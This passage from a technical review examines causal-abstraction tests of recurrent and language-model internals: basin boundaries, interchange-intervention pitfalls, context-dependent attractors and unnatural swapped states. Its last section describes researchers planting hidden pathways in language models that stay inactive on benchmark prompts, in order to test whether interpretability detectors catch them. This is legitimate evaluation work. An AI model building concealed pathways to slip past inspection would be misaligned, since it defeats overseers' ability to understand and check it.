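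*Riddled Basins of Attraction in Systems Exhibiting Extreme Events* (2017) also describes riddling, in two coupled model neurons. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, studied the training process itself, where the state is the list of weights and the attractors are where training can end up. In a network with four weights, they derived riddling and measured an exponent of 0.080. In a deep image classifier, the exponent was indistinguishable from zero over ten orders of magnitude. These results bear on whether two training runs give the same network, but not on whether a trained network's hidden state has a reliable label. *The Basins Zoo* (2025), a catalogue of systems with several attractors, puts smooth, fractal, Wada, riddled and intermingled boundaries in separate categories, so whether a new network has an irregular boundary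 needs to be tested rather than assumed.

### Swaps that land between basins

A network may avoid its boundaries in ordinary runs and still end up on one after a swap. Suppose two units, h₁ and h₂, have a sum u and a difference v that follow

du/dt = u − u³
dv/dt = −v

The attractors are (½, ½) and (−½, −½), and the label is the sign of u. If the base run is at rest at the first attractor and the source run at the second, copying h₁ from source to base gives (−½, ½), where u is 0. This new state is on the basin boundary and settles at the saddle (0, 0) instead of at either attractor.

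A small change in the source can now change the new state's label. If the source had been at (−0.49, −0.49), the new state would have u = 0.01, take 5.3 time units to reach u = 0.9, and keep the base's label. If the source had been at (−0.51, −0.51), the new state would have u = −0.01 and get the source's label.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which swaps along a learned direction, can cause the same problem. If that direction makes an angle θ with the line between the two attractors, the swap between them produces

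u = 1 − 2cos²θ

A perfect direction gives u = −1, and an error of 45 degrees puts the state on the boundary. An error of 40 degrees gives u = −0.17, from which the network still settles at the correct attractor. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can therefore be 100 per cent with a very inaccurate direction, provided it is measured after the network settles and no input arrives before then. Varying the delay before the next input would expose the error.

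The consequences could be worse in a network like Kong and Lai's. When they centred a slice on a random state instead of a stored pattern, nearly the whole slice was riddled-like. A swap that mixes coordinates from two heads can easily produce a state outside both, and the outcome may then depend on differences too small to control.

### Worst-case and average error

Exact abstraction allows no failures, so a single state near a boundary can rule it out. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, replace the requirement of equality with a distance d between high-level outcomes. With L for the network, H for the high-level model and c for the background conditions, which here are the later inputs, the error is

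max over i and c of d(τ(L under i and c), H under ω(i) and c)

The high-level model is an α-approximate abstraction if this error is at most α (this α is not the uncertainty exponent). If the error is zero, the abstraction is exact. Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose the distance, since some mistakes matter more than others.

The obvious distance for a basin label is 0 if the predicted label is right and 1 if it is wrong. The worst-case error is then 1 if the prediction is wrong for even one combination of state and input, and 0 otherwise. Beckers and colleagues therefore also define errors that average over the background conditions, or over both those conditions and the different ways to carry out an intervention.

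The one-unit flip-flop shows how much the choice matters. Suppose the high-level model predicts that a pulse of −½ leaves a positive label unchanged. This prediction is correct only for states above 0.75. The unit receives this pulse after one in five swaps and receives no other input. Of the states inserted to make the label positive, 1% are below 0.75.

| How the error treats inserted states and inputs | Error |
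|---|---|
| Worst state, worst input | 1 |
| Worst state, average over inputs | 0.2 |
| Average over both | 0.002 |

Averaging only over inputs leaves a large error, because the worst intervention inserts a state near the boundary every time. Averaging over inserted states as well reduces the error to 0.002, or an IIA of 99.8 per cent for these swaps. But if the researcher inserted states spread evenly between 0 and 1, three quarters of them would be below 0.75 and the error would rise to 0.15, so an average error is hard to interpret without knowing the distribution of inserted states.

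Beckers and colleagues defend averaging with the example of setting a room to 70°F. Superheating one corner and freezing the rest could produce the right average, but nobody setting the temperature intends that. They argue that abstractions are often useful because they exclude rare boundary cases. This is a good argument if a network's ordinary runs stay away from its boundaries. It is weaker for swaps, which can insert states that ordinary runs never visit, and it fails if someone deliberately looks for inputs that make the network go wrong.

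Irregular boundaries affect averages less than they affect individual predictions. *Potentials and Limits to Basin Stability Estimation* (2016) finds that even when the boundary is fractal, random sampling gives meaningful estimates of the probability of staying in a basin. A researcher may therefore know, for example, that 3 per cent of swaps fail without being able to predict which ones will.

### Finding boundaries from data

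A researcher who has the network can check the basin label of any single state by running the network forward from that state. Mapping a whole boundary this way quickly becomes impossible as the number of dimensions grows. A grid with 200 points per dimension has 40,000 points in two dimensions and about 10²³ in ten.

One alternative is to train a classifier on a sample of labelled states. Shena, Kaloudis and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the approximation of basins of attraction using deep neural networks*, using the Lorenz system, three equations from a model of convection. They varied a parameter r that makes the basins more complicated as it rises. On a slice through the state space, the classifier was 97 per cent accurate at r = 12 and r = 16, but about 88 per cent at r = 20, where parts of the boundary are fractal. A larger classifier did not help substantially.

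Shena and colleagues use states where the classifier's output is close to 0.5 to roughly locate the boundary. The Lorenz equations have no noise, so every state off the boundary has a definite destination. An output of 0.5 there reflects only the classifier's uncertainty about that destination, so it is not a committor probability.

*Generative Learning of Separatrices*, the 2026 method that adds a generative model, measures the classifier's uncertainty by switching off random parts of it and seeing how much its predictions vary. It keeps the most uncertain 10 per cent of states and trains the generative model to produce more like them. On the Lorenz system, again at r = 20, the researchers compared the results with a boundary computed from the equations:

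| Measure | Classifier alone | With generative model |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between estimated and computed boundary | 3.05 | 1.58 |
| Share of the computed boundary covered | 96.7% | 99% |
| Largest distance between the two | 20.9 | 20.58 |

The average error fell by almost half, but the worst error barely changed. The method can therefore help locate a boundary, but it can't guarantee that a particular state is far from one. It may also produce false boundaries where training data are sparse, because the classifier is uncertain there too.

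The cut-off adds another error because keeping 10 per cent of the states marks the same share of the sampled region as boundary, however thin the boundary is. In a model of a chemical reactor, keeping only 3 per cent gave the most stable results. A test on a fractal boundary compared the generated points with the classifier's uncertain points, not with the true boundary. The close match therefore shows that the generative model copied the classifier well, but not that it found the fractal.

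The boundary can be found more exactly from the network's weights if it uses rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through. Such a network is linear within each of many regions. The algorithm in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* starts at a saddle, where the boundary is a flat surface along the directions in which states approach the saddle. It runs sample points from that surface backwards in time into neighbouring regions, fits the next flat or curved piece there, and repeats.

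Tracing the boundary this way requires an update that can run backwards, which the researchers encouraged with a penalty during training. They checked the result by measuring how close runs from the traced boundary came to the saddle, compared with runs from random states. The score, which is near 1 if the two groups separate cleanly, was 0.95 for a network trained to choose between two options and 0.76 for a larger one trained on recordings from a neuron. The construction fails if the boundary is fractal, although the algorithm can still detect some of the surface crossings that cause fractal structure.

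### Three repairs

One fix is to restrict the abstraction to states well inside a basin, as the core around each attractor did for the flip-flop. Tracing the boundary shows how large that region can be. In the two-choice network above, the attractors were about 0.34 and 0.32 from the boundary. If the tracing is complete, a swap that lands within 0.32 of the second attractor still sets the right label, as long as no input arrives before the network settles.

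In Kong and Lai's networks, the heads are the natural safe regions. The researchers define a head's radius r as the size of random push from which the network returns to the stored pattern 90 per cent of the time. They found that ordinary recall depends on reaching the head. A short segment of the pattern, fed in as a cue, pulls the hidden state towards the right trajectory at a rate λ. Starting from a typical distance d₀, the cue needs to last about

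(1/λ) ln(d₀/r)

steps. Predictions from separately measured values of λ and r were off by 0.65 steps on average. This is good evidence that the heads matter in normal use and that the tentacles mostly don't.

The abstraction doesn't describe states outside the allowed set, so a researcher must check that the network stays within that set when it matters, and must discard or redo swaps that land outside it. The researcher must also report how many swaps this removes, because discarding every failure would make any abstraction look perfect.

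A second repair adds the value "undecided" for states near a boundary. It keeps every state in the model and marks those whose label may not last. But "undecided" has no reliable update rule. In dx/dt = x − x³, suppose it covers all states between −0.1 and 0.1. Without input, 0.05 becomes positive and −0.05 becomes negative. The state 0.05 leaves the undecided region after 0.7 time units, while 0.001 takes 4.6. The high-level model can only list the possible outcomes, so it predicts less than it did with the original label. In a riddled-like network, most of the state space would be undecided.

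The third repair replaces the basin label with the probability of ending at the positive attractor. In a noisy system, this probability is called the committor, and it distinguishes a state with a 56 per cent chance of ending there from one with a 92 per cent chance. Researchers can test it by grouping swaps by their predicted probability. Among swaps that set it to 0.7, about 70 per cent should end at the positive attractor.

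Estimating the committor takes many more runs. If the true probability is 0.5, an estimate from 100 runs has a standard error of 5 percentage points. The committor may also omit differences that matter, since two states can both have a probability of 0.5 while one is near the saddle and the other is far along the boundary, and the same input may affect them differently. In a network without noise, a known state has only one destination, so the probability also depends on the size of error the researcher assumes.

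For a noiseless network that rests near its attractors, restricting the states is usually the best choice because it keeps the label simple and the update rule exact. If noise is part of how the network works, the committor is worth computing for states inside the noisy band. The label "undecided" is more useful for flagging doubtful swaps than as a value in the high-level model.

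## Inputs and contexts that change the flow

The basins and line attractors described so far are defined for a fixed reference input, usually zero. But networks process changing inputs, and each change can move or remove an attractor or a basin boundary.

### How long a pulse has to last

Add an input u to the system with attractors at 1 and −1:

dx/dt = x − x³ + u

As u rises from zero, the negative attractor and the basin boundary move towards each other. At u = 0.3 they are at −0.79 and −0.34. At about 0.385 they meet and disappear, leaving only the positive attractor. Negative inputs eliminate the positive attractor in the same way, so the system has two basins while |u| is below about 0.385 and one beyond that.

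An input of 0.3 therefore never flips a settled unit, however long it lasts. The unit moves from −1 to −0.79 and goes back when the input stops. A stronger input flips the unit, but only if it lasts long enough to carry the state past 0, the boundary at zero input:

| Input | Time from −1 to 0 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | never |
| 0.4 | 17.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 |

Most of the delay occurs near −0.58, where the attractor and the boundary met and the flow is still slow. A pulse of 0.5 lasting 4 time units leaves the state at −0.32, from which it returns to −1. If the pulse lasts 6 units, the state reaches 0.77 and continues to 1.

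The high-level rule must therefore include the pulse's length as well as its strength. Even then, the label alone doesn't determine the outcome for pulses of about 5 time units. A state at −0.8 needs only 4.3 time units to reach 0, so a pulse of 4.7 time units flips it but doesn't flip a state at −1. The rule is exact again if every pulse of strength 0.5 lasts either less than 4 time units or more than 6, and the unit has time to settle between pulses.

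*A neural-astrocyte architecture implements a hybrid automaton for evidence accumulation* (2026) describes a network with a similar delay. A hybrid automaton has discrete states and a continuous flow within each one. Reward is the input that changes the flow in this network. Repeated reward keeps the network at the attractor for its current action, and repeated failure moves it towards the attractor for another. Where the unrewarded flow is flatter, the switch takes more time steps, and the network can repeat the old action for an extra trial.

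### Two line attractors that never coexist

An input that stays on for a whole trial can act as a context by determining how the network responds to its other inputs. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) give the best-known example in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. They trained two monkeys to watch a display of red and green dots moving left or right. A cue indicated whether to judge the motion or the colour, and the monkey answered by looking at one of two targets.

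The recordings, from 388 single neurons and 1,014 small groups of neurons, mostly contradicted a common theory at the time, that the brain filters out the irrelevant feature before it reaches the prefrontal cortex. In one monkey, strong irrelevant motion shifted the population's activity more than relevant motion of medium strength did, yet it had almost no effect on the monkey's choice. The second monkey's motion signals also contradicted the theory, but its colour signals were ambiguous.

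Mante and colleagues trained a recurrent network on a similar task to find out how the same input could affect the choice in one context but not the other. The network received noisy motion and colour evidence plus a context input, and had to output +1 or −1 at the end. With the sensory inputs off, they found a line of approximate fixed points in each context, with a stable attractor at each end, one for each choice. The two lines ran in the same direction through different parts of the state space, and each existed only under its own context input.

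Mante and colleagues then started the network at these fixed points and gave it one-millisecond pulses. A motion pulse at first moved the state about equally far along the line in both contexts. As the network relaxed, the state moved further along the line in the motion context and moved back in the colour context. The line had nearly the same direction in both contexts, but the selection vector ℓ, which determines how much of an input the network retains, changed direction. In each context, ℓ was aligned with the relevant input and perpendicular to the irrelevant one.

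The two-unit integrator from earlier sections can do the same if the context changes the sign of one weight:

Motion context: x(t+1) = x(t) + ½y(t)
Colour context: x(t+1) = x(t) − ½y(t)

In both contexts, y halves at every step and the x-axis is the line attractor. The selection vector is (1, 1) in the motion context and (1, −1) in the colour context. One unit of motion evidence adds (½, ½) to the state, and one unit of colour evidence adds (½, −½). In either context, a unit of motion evidence therefore moves the network from (0, 0) to (½, ½). The network then settles at (1, 0) in the motion context and returns to (0, 0) in the colour context.

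A real context input leaves the weights unchanged, but *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling* explains how a constant input can have the same effect as changing them. The input moves the slow point around which the network operates, which changes each unit's sensitivity there. For example, a tanh unit passes on small changes at full strength when its total input is 0, but at only 42 per cent when its total input is 1. If y reaches x through two groups of units with opposite effects, a context input that saturates one group can reverse the sign of y's overall effect on x.

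Mante and colleagues also trained two variants with different resting states. One had an urgency signal that pushed it towards a decision, and its slow points drifted to a single stable state in each context. The other learned from strong evidence without internal noise, and had a saddle in place of a line attractor. Both still selected the relevant input with a selection vector. A running total is a poor variable for the saddle network because its state soon moves to one of the two choices. Researchers therefore have to establish separately how a network selects its input and what it stores.

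### Where context goes in the high-level model

Let z be the stored total, m the motion evidence, k the colour evidence and c the context. A causal model can include c in at least three ways.

The first option makes the context c a parent of z, meaning a variable that z's update rule depends on. There is one total, z, and z(t+1) is z(t) + m(t) if c is "motion" and z(t) + k(t) if c is "colour". The second keeps a separate total for each context, and the output depends on the current context's total. The third treats a change of context as a change of mechanism. Each context has its own model with its own rule for z, and c isn't a variable in either model.

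All three predict the same outputs if the context stays fixed for a whole trial, as it did for the monkeys. Their predictions differ when a researcher moves a value between contexts. Suppose the source run has a total of 5 in the motion context, while the base run has a total of 2 in the colour context and receives one more unit of colour evidence after the swap.

| Context in the model | Effect of the swap | Final total in the base run |
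|---|---|---|
| Parent of z | The shared total becomes 5 | 6 |
| Separate totals | The motion total becomes 5, the colour total stays at 2 | 3 |
| Change of mechanism | Undefined without a match between the two models' values | No prediction |

If the totals are separate, the 5 would affect the output only if the context later changed to motion. If the context changes the mechanism, the researcher first has to decide which value in the colour model corresponds to 5 in the motion model. If that value is also 5, the prediction is the same as for a parent variable. The parent model is more informative because it requires the two values to match, so a swap can disprove it.

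Mante and colleagues' network fits the parent model best. The same output weights read the choice from both line attractors, and in the colour context no line attractor would hold a separate motion total. But they never moved a stored value from one context to the other, so the fit is inferred from the geometry.

Such a swap has to read the value with the source context's selection vector and use the base context's for the value it replaces. In the two-unit network, where the line has the same direction r in both contexts, the formula is

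h′ = h_base + r(ℓ_source·h_source − ℓ_base·h_base)

If the source is passing through (3, 2) in the motion context, its stored value is 5. If the base is at rest at (2, 0) in the colour context, swapping in that value correctly moves it to (5, 0). Copying the whole source state instead gives (3, 2), which settles at 1 under the colour context's flow. In Mante and colleagues' network, the two lines also lie in different places, so the researcher would have to choose a zero point on each, such as the state where the output is 0.

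A direction learned in one context can fail completely in the other. Distributed alignment search should find the direction (1, 1) if it trains on unsettled states in the motion context. An orthogonal swap along that direction moves the base from (2, 0) to (3.5, 1.5). In the colour context this state settles at 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, so the swap has no lasting effect. A researcher could easily and wrongly conclude that the network stores no total in the colour context.

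Changing the context in the middle of a run can also alter the stored value. For example, the state (3, 2) holds 5 in the motion context and 1 in the colour context. The rule that z survives a change of context is exact only if the network settles before the change.

### Other ways to select an input

Later work has shown that a turning selection vector is only one of several possible mechanisms. With s as the selection vector, Pagan and colleagues split the difference that context makes to an input's lasting effect, s·i, into two terms:

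(average s)·(change in i) + (change in s)·(average i)

The first term covers changes to the input before or as it arrives, and the second covers changes to the recurrent dynamics. The first term splits further into changes in the input's direction along the line and changes across it. A change along the line affects the position immediately, while a change across the line or in the recurrent dynamics takes effect only as the state relaxes.

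The rats judged either the location or the pitch of a series of sounds. In seven rats, the directions along which choices developed in the two contexts differed by 1.6 degrees on average, which supports using one shared variable. But the rats relied on different mixtures of the three mechanisms, even though they all performed well. Networks trained with standard gradient descent covered only one corner of the range that the data allowed.

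The monkey recordings are ambiguous too. *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics* reports that a model with context-dependent recurrent dynamics and a model with subtly changing inputs fitted them equally well. Swaps could distinguish these explanations in an artificial network. If only the inputs change, ℓ is the same in both contexts, and a swap direction learned in one should work in the other. If ℓ changes direction between contexts, the transfer should fail, as it did in the two-unit example.

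A single selection vector per context may also be too simple. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025) examines how a trained network's response to each input changes during a trial. At first, both inputs were partly aligned with the leading direction of the recurrent weights. The relevant input then became more aligned and the irrelevant one less, so the strength of selection depended on time as well as context.

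Networks can learn context-dependent integration without line attractors. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 ordinary networks on this task, with ten random seeds at each of four initial weight scales. All 40 learned two line attractors. They then trained further networks with a penalty if their activity could linearly predict an ordinary network's activity. These networks also learned the task, but their activity oscillated instead of following a line of slow points. The two contexts differed in the shape of the path the activity took, not in the part of the state space it occupied.

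Networks trained with a similar penalty solved the three-bit flip-flop without using fixed-point attractors as memories. Position along a line is therefore a good first guess for a network trained in the ordinary way, but the task doesn't require it, and a network could implement the same high-level sum with a quite different abstraction map.

### Attractors shared across fifteen tasks

A model with separate variables for each context quickly becomes unwieldy when there are many contexts. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) examined networks that had learned 15 tasks at once. A rule input tells the network which task to do, and a fixation input tells it when to respond. Apart from noise, both inputs are constant within each period of a trial, so each period has its own fixed points.

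In one task, MemoryPro, the network receives a direction, stores it through a delay and then responds in that direction. It stores the direction as an angle on an approximate ring of fixed points. During the delay, the ring is oriented so that the output weights don't pick up the angle. When the fixation input switches off, the ring rotates and the angle appears in the output.

To check whether this was one ring or two, Driscoll and colleagues mixed the delay input with the response input in steps of 5 per cent. They found a ring at every step, moving smoothly from one position to the other. They used the same method between tasks. MemoryAnti requires a response opposite to the stimulus. While the stimulus is present, the two rules send the state to different fixed points, but both tasks then use the same ring, organized by response direction.

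A single angle variable with the task rule as its parent would describe this well. Suppose the source is a MemoryPro run with a stimulus at 90 degrees, and the base is a MemoryAnti run with a stimulus at 0 degrees. The base would normally respond at 180 degrees. If the source's angle is swapped in during the delay, the base should respond at 90, because the reversal happens before the angle reaches the ring. A response at 270 would mean that the ring stored the stimulus angle and the network reversed it later.

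Driscoll and colleagues tested the motifs with lesions instead of swaps. They grouped units by the task periods in which their activity varied most between stimuli, then set the output of one group at a time to zero. Silencing the group active in delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. The fixed points of the stimulus period barely changed, but during the response the ring no longer rotated far enough to reach the output. Silencing the group for "anti" stimuli had little effect on the fixed points of MemoryPro. The other four lesions they describe removed the processing of one or the other stimulus channel, the memory for categories, or the memory for continuous angles, and mainly affected the tasks that needed them.

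These results are strong evidence that the network reuses parts of its dynamics, but less direct evidence for a shared variable, because a lesion doesn't replace the stored angle with a chosen one. The grouping also used an arbitrary cut-off, and for the two memory lesions the researchers combined neighbouring groups. In networks with tanh units, similar groups existed but did not line up with individual units, so silencing units would not isolate them.

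Reuse also has limits. For two tasks, one with a delayed "anti" response and one with an immediate "pro" response, the relevant fixed point jumped as the rule input changed. Driscoll and colleagues tried only the straight path between the two inputs, and they note that another path might have connected the fixed points smoothly.

The network could quickly learn a new task that needed only familiar motifs by training just the weights from the new rule input. Networks that had learned only the two tasks with the motifs needed for MemoryAnti learned it about as fast as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks that had not learned the "anti" motif learned it slowly or not at all. Since the recurrent weights stayed fixed, the new rule input must have worked by steering the state through dynamics the network already had.

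Even when two tasks share fixed points, a swap may affect them differently. *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator* (2026) describes two linear networks that follow the same path and have the same eigenvalues, but a push on one unit has a lasting effect on the other unit in only one of the networks. The motion and colour contexts of the two-unit network also have identical resting states but respond differently to a push on y. The study also measured responses to small pushes in a 256-unit network trained on Driscoll and colleagues' tasks. The effects of these pushes stayed fairly local in tasks that called for an immediate reaction, but extended across the delay in memory tasks.

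There is also some evidence for reuse in brains. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025), in *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*, trained monkeys to switch between three related tasks. The same subspaces of neural activity carried the relevant information in several tasks, and each task engaged them differently.

### Attractors that move with the input

As *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* notes, researchers can use fixed points to study these multitask networks because the inputs are constant within each period. If the input changes at every step, there may be no fixed points. *The Echo Index and multistability in input-driven recurrent neural networks* (Ceni, Ashwin and colleagues, 2020) replaces the fixed point with an attracting solution that moves. This is a sequence of states, one for each time step, that follows the network's update rule for a given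 input sequence and attracts all nearby states.

The echo index is the number of such solutions for a given input sequence. The index is defined only if almost every starting state ends up following one of them and the solutions always stay at least some minimum distance apart. An index of 1 means the starting state eventually stops affecting the network's state. If the index is 2, the network can follow either of two paths under the same input, so which path it follows can store one bit.

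Basins at a constant input are a good guide if the input varies little. Ceni and colleagues prove that each stable fixed point that attracts nearby states at a steady rate becomes a moving solution if the input stays close enough to the constant value. If the input varies more, the basin boundaries and the number of solutions can change.

One of their examples has two units that don't affect each other. The second unit follows

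x₂(t+1) = ¾x₂(t) + ¼tanh(1.5x₂(t) + v(t))

where v switches at random between 0.15 and −0.15. This network has an echo index of 2 for every such input sequence. At zero input, symmetry puts the basin boundary at x₂ = 0. For the particular sequence they simulated, the boundary at the starting step was near −0.113. The state (0.1, −0.1) therefore has a negative label at zero input, but under the real input it joined the upper solution.

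Using the moving boundary to define the label wouldn't correct this, because the boundary's current position depends on inputs the network hasn't yet received. The label would then no longer be a function of the hidden state alone. It is safer to keep only the states that have the same outcome under every allowed input sequence. Here, those are the states with x₂ above about 0.32 or below about −0.32, which are the boundaries when the input stays forever at −0.15 or 0.15, respectively. The upper solution stays between about 0.75 and 0.91, so a swap that lands on or near it sets the label reliably.

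In a second example, the basins at zero input give the wrong number of memories:

x(t+1) = tanh(1.01x(t) + w·u(t))

Here u varies at random between −1 and 1, and w sets its strength. Without input, the unit has two attractors, at about 0.17 and −0.17, and looks like a one-bit memory. The memory still works at w = 0.0006, where the echo index is 2. When w is raised to 0.01, the echo index is 1. The state still spends time near each of the old attractors, but the input determines when it moves between them, and runs from different starting states merge. The index can drop to 1 once w exceeds about 0.0007. Analyzing the network at zero input would therefore reveal two basins that it cannot use as a lasting memory under ordinary input.

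A network with a low echo index can still have a good memory. In the one-unit flip-flop, a full pulse sets the bit regardless of its previous value, so two runs with the same recurring pulses soon become identical and the echo index is 1. Yet the bit is a good variable, because its value depends on the last pulse. To count the values a network can hold between pulses, the researcher has to leave out the pulses that set them.

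Ceni and colleagues studied a 500-unit network in which context is a stored variable with its own update rule rather than an outside input. The network receives two continually varying signals, and brief pulses, about 100 steps apart on average, set which signal it passes on. When they switched the pulses off but kept the signals, each of 100 random starting states converged to one of two time-varying solutions, one for each context.

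To swap this context, a researcher needs a point on the other moving solution under the base run's signals. The source run's state generally won't be that point, because it also reflects the source's recent signals. One way to find the right point is to start a second copy of the network in the other context and feed it the base run's past signals, without the context pulses, until the copy converges. Replacing the base run's state with the copy's state at the same step should switch which signal the network passes on, without the brief output error that the source run's state could cause.

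## Why passing a swap test is not enough

After a swap, a network can produce the output the high-level model predicts without computing it from the variable in question. A flexible enough map can supply the answer itself, and a swap can push the network into states that activate parts it never uses in ordinary runs.

### Maps that contain the answers

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that if the maps may be arbitrarily complicated, some map aligns any network that performs a task with any algorithm for that task. The proof has five premises:

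| Premise | Meaning | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Countable inputs | One could list all the possible inputs | Text and digital images |
| No lost information | Different inputs never give the same hidden state in any layer | Almost always for untrained transformers with exact arithmetic |
| Reachable outputs | In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output | Usually, though a very large vocabulary can prevent it |
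| Enough room | Each variable gets its own coordinate, in the right order, and each layer has one to spare | Networks much larger than the algorithm |
| Correct network | The network solves the task | Most networks worth explaining |

The proof constructs an invertible map for each layer from hidden states to new coordinates. There are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so the map can give every hidden state that occurs a different number in every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so any variable of any algorithm can be read from it.

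In one swap on the addition network from earlier, the base input is (1, 2, 3) and the source input is (4, 5, 6). Swapping S₁ in the algorithm gives 12. In the network, the swap combines one coordinate from the source with the remaining coordinates from the base. No ordinary run produces this combination, so the map in the proof can assign it to an unused hidden state from which the network outputs 12, perhaps one very close to the state for (3, 4, 5). The swap then succeeds even if the network never computes x + y, because the correct answer is built into the map.

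Such maps can be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues tested language models of 31 to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". With a nonlinear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100 per cent even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to 100 per cent only in the fully trained model. In small untrained networks on a different task, the most complex maps reached an IIA above 80 per cent.

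However, the maps for the language models failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that a map learned from some inputs will work on others. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a useful safeguard, although some of the learned maps generalised to unseen inputs of the same kind.

### Maps computed from the flow

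Basin labels with curved boundaries and positions read along curved fibres are nonlinear maps, so the objection applies to them too. The theorem covers only algorithms without loops, but this hardly weakens the objection, because a recurrent network run for a fixed number of steps has no loops. A more important limit is that the proof chooses a separate map for each layer, while a recurrent abstraction uses the same τ at every step. The proof also assumes that the whole input arrives at the start. If input keeps arriving after the swap, the network has to respond correctly to all of it from the inserted state, so storing an answer in that state is not enough.

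The best reply is that researchers find these maps without fitting them to swap results. They can find basin labels by running the network forward, before scoring any swap, and the result can count against the hypothesis. For example, if random initial weights make every step a contraction, the network has only one basin, and no choice of swaps can make it look like a one-bit memory.

But a swap can still amount to looking up the answer. For example, the attractor swap inserts a resting state that already stores the intended bits.

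As part of the map, the analyst also chooses which states the abstraction covers and over what time horizon. Covering fewer states can remove failures. To see why the horizon matters, suppose the recurrent weight in the one-unit flip-flop is ½ instead of 2. Without input, the unit's sign never changes, so the sign passes every noise-free swap test. But the state shrinks from 0.96 to below 0.001 in ten steps. The sign is a usable bit for a few steps, but it isn't a basin label, because all states flow to 0 and so share one basin.

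The third choice is how to count and name the attractors. Eight attractors can be labeled with three bits in 8! = 40,320 ways, or 840 if we ignore the order of the bits and which value of each is called positive. Kolen's objection that extracted states reflect the researcher's choices would be serious if all 840 worked. In a flip-flop whose pulses set one bit at a time, only one of the 840 gives every bit its own update rule. Step consistency therefore settles this choice, but not the region or the horizon. Researchers should fix those on one set of runs and score swaps on another.

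### States the network never visits

Even with a well-chosen map, swaps can give misleading results if they put the network in states that ordinary runs never reach. Grant and colleagues, in their study of divergent representations, prove that swapping coordinates almost always produces such a state eventually. Suppose the states that ordinary runs reach fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Swaps are certain to stay within the ordinary states only if those states fill a box with its sides along the coordinate axes.

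Some of these displacements are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W, a displacement v with Wv = 0 has no effect on the result. Grant and colleagues also describe a subspace that affects the output only through the signs of its coordinates. A swap can produce a combination of values there that never occurs naturally, but the output stays the same as long as no sign changes. A basin label is similar, because many different states share the same label.

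Other displacements activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is silent in ordinary runs. Grant and colleagues give an example with three hidden units, where a positive total means class A:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, both kinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
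| First kind of B after the intervention | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The intervention adds the average difference between A and B states to a B state. The answer changes to A, as intended, but only because of unit 3, which no natural state activates. Moving the altered state back among the natural A states deactivates unit 3, and the answer no longer changes.

The effect of a displacement can also depend on context. In an extended version of this network, the altered state gives answer A when a context signal is below 0.75 and answer C when it is above. Without the intervention, no signal below 1 would produce C. A test that uses only signals below 0.75 would miss this difference. In a recurrent network, later inputs act as the context.

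Grant and colleagues stress that whether a displacement is harmful depends on the claim being made. A displacement that leaves the final output unchanged may still change an intermediate layer and mislead someone studying that layer. They reduced divergence by training the swap to land near the average of natural states that have the intended values. In a synthetic task, this cut one measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 while IIA stayed above 99 per cent. But they had no general way to tell harmful displacements from harmless ones.

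### Planted pathways in language models

Methods for detecting harmful displacements are hard to test because nobody knows which swaps in a real network succeeded for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, solved this by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Each planted unit fires only if activity in a chosen direction exceeds the highest level it reaches on any benchmark prompt, so the pathways stay inactive on all of those prompts and the models' answers don't change.

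The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". The researchers ran about 1.4 million interventions, with the pathways on and then off. They counted an intervention as a wrong-mechanism success if it gave the intended answer only with the pathways on.

Liu and Chen then compared ways of detecting these cases among the successful interventions. They scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a random wrong-mechanism success above a random genuine one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

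The obvious detector measures the distance from the altered state to the nearest natural state. An alternative looks downstream. It reruns the model with every later neuron it covers clamped to the range seen in natural runs with the same answer, then measures how much of the model's preference for that answer disappears. In three of the four kinds of pathway, some individual neurons leave their natural range. In the fourth, 128 neurons each stay within range and only their combination is unnatural. For this kind, a further version first moves the later activity close to natural examples, then clamps it. These are the scores on the he-or-she task:

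| Model | Distance, all pathways | Clamping, visible pathways | Clamping, in-range pathways | Further version, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.35–0.46 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.25–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.35–0.44 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.32 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Distance did worse than guessing in every model, which means wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change flip the decision, while a genuine success often needs a larger one. On the is-or-are task, distance never scored above 0.62. Clamping works well for the visible pathways, but those are close to what it was designed to detect. The in-range pathways are the harder test, and no method detected them reliably in all the models.

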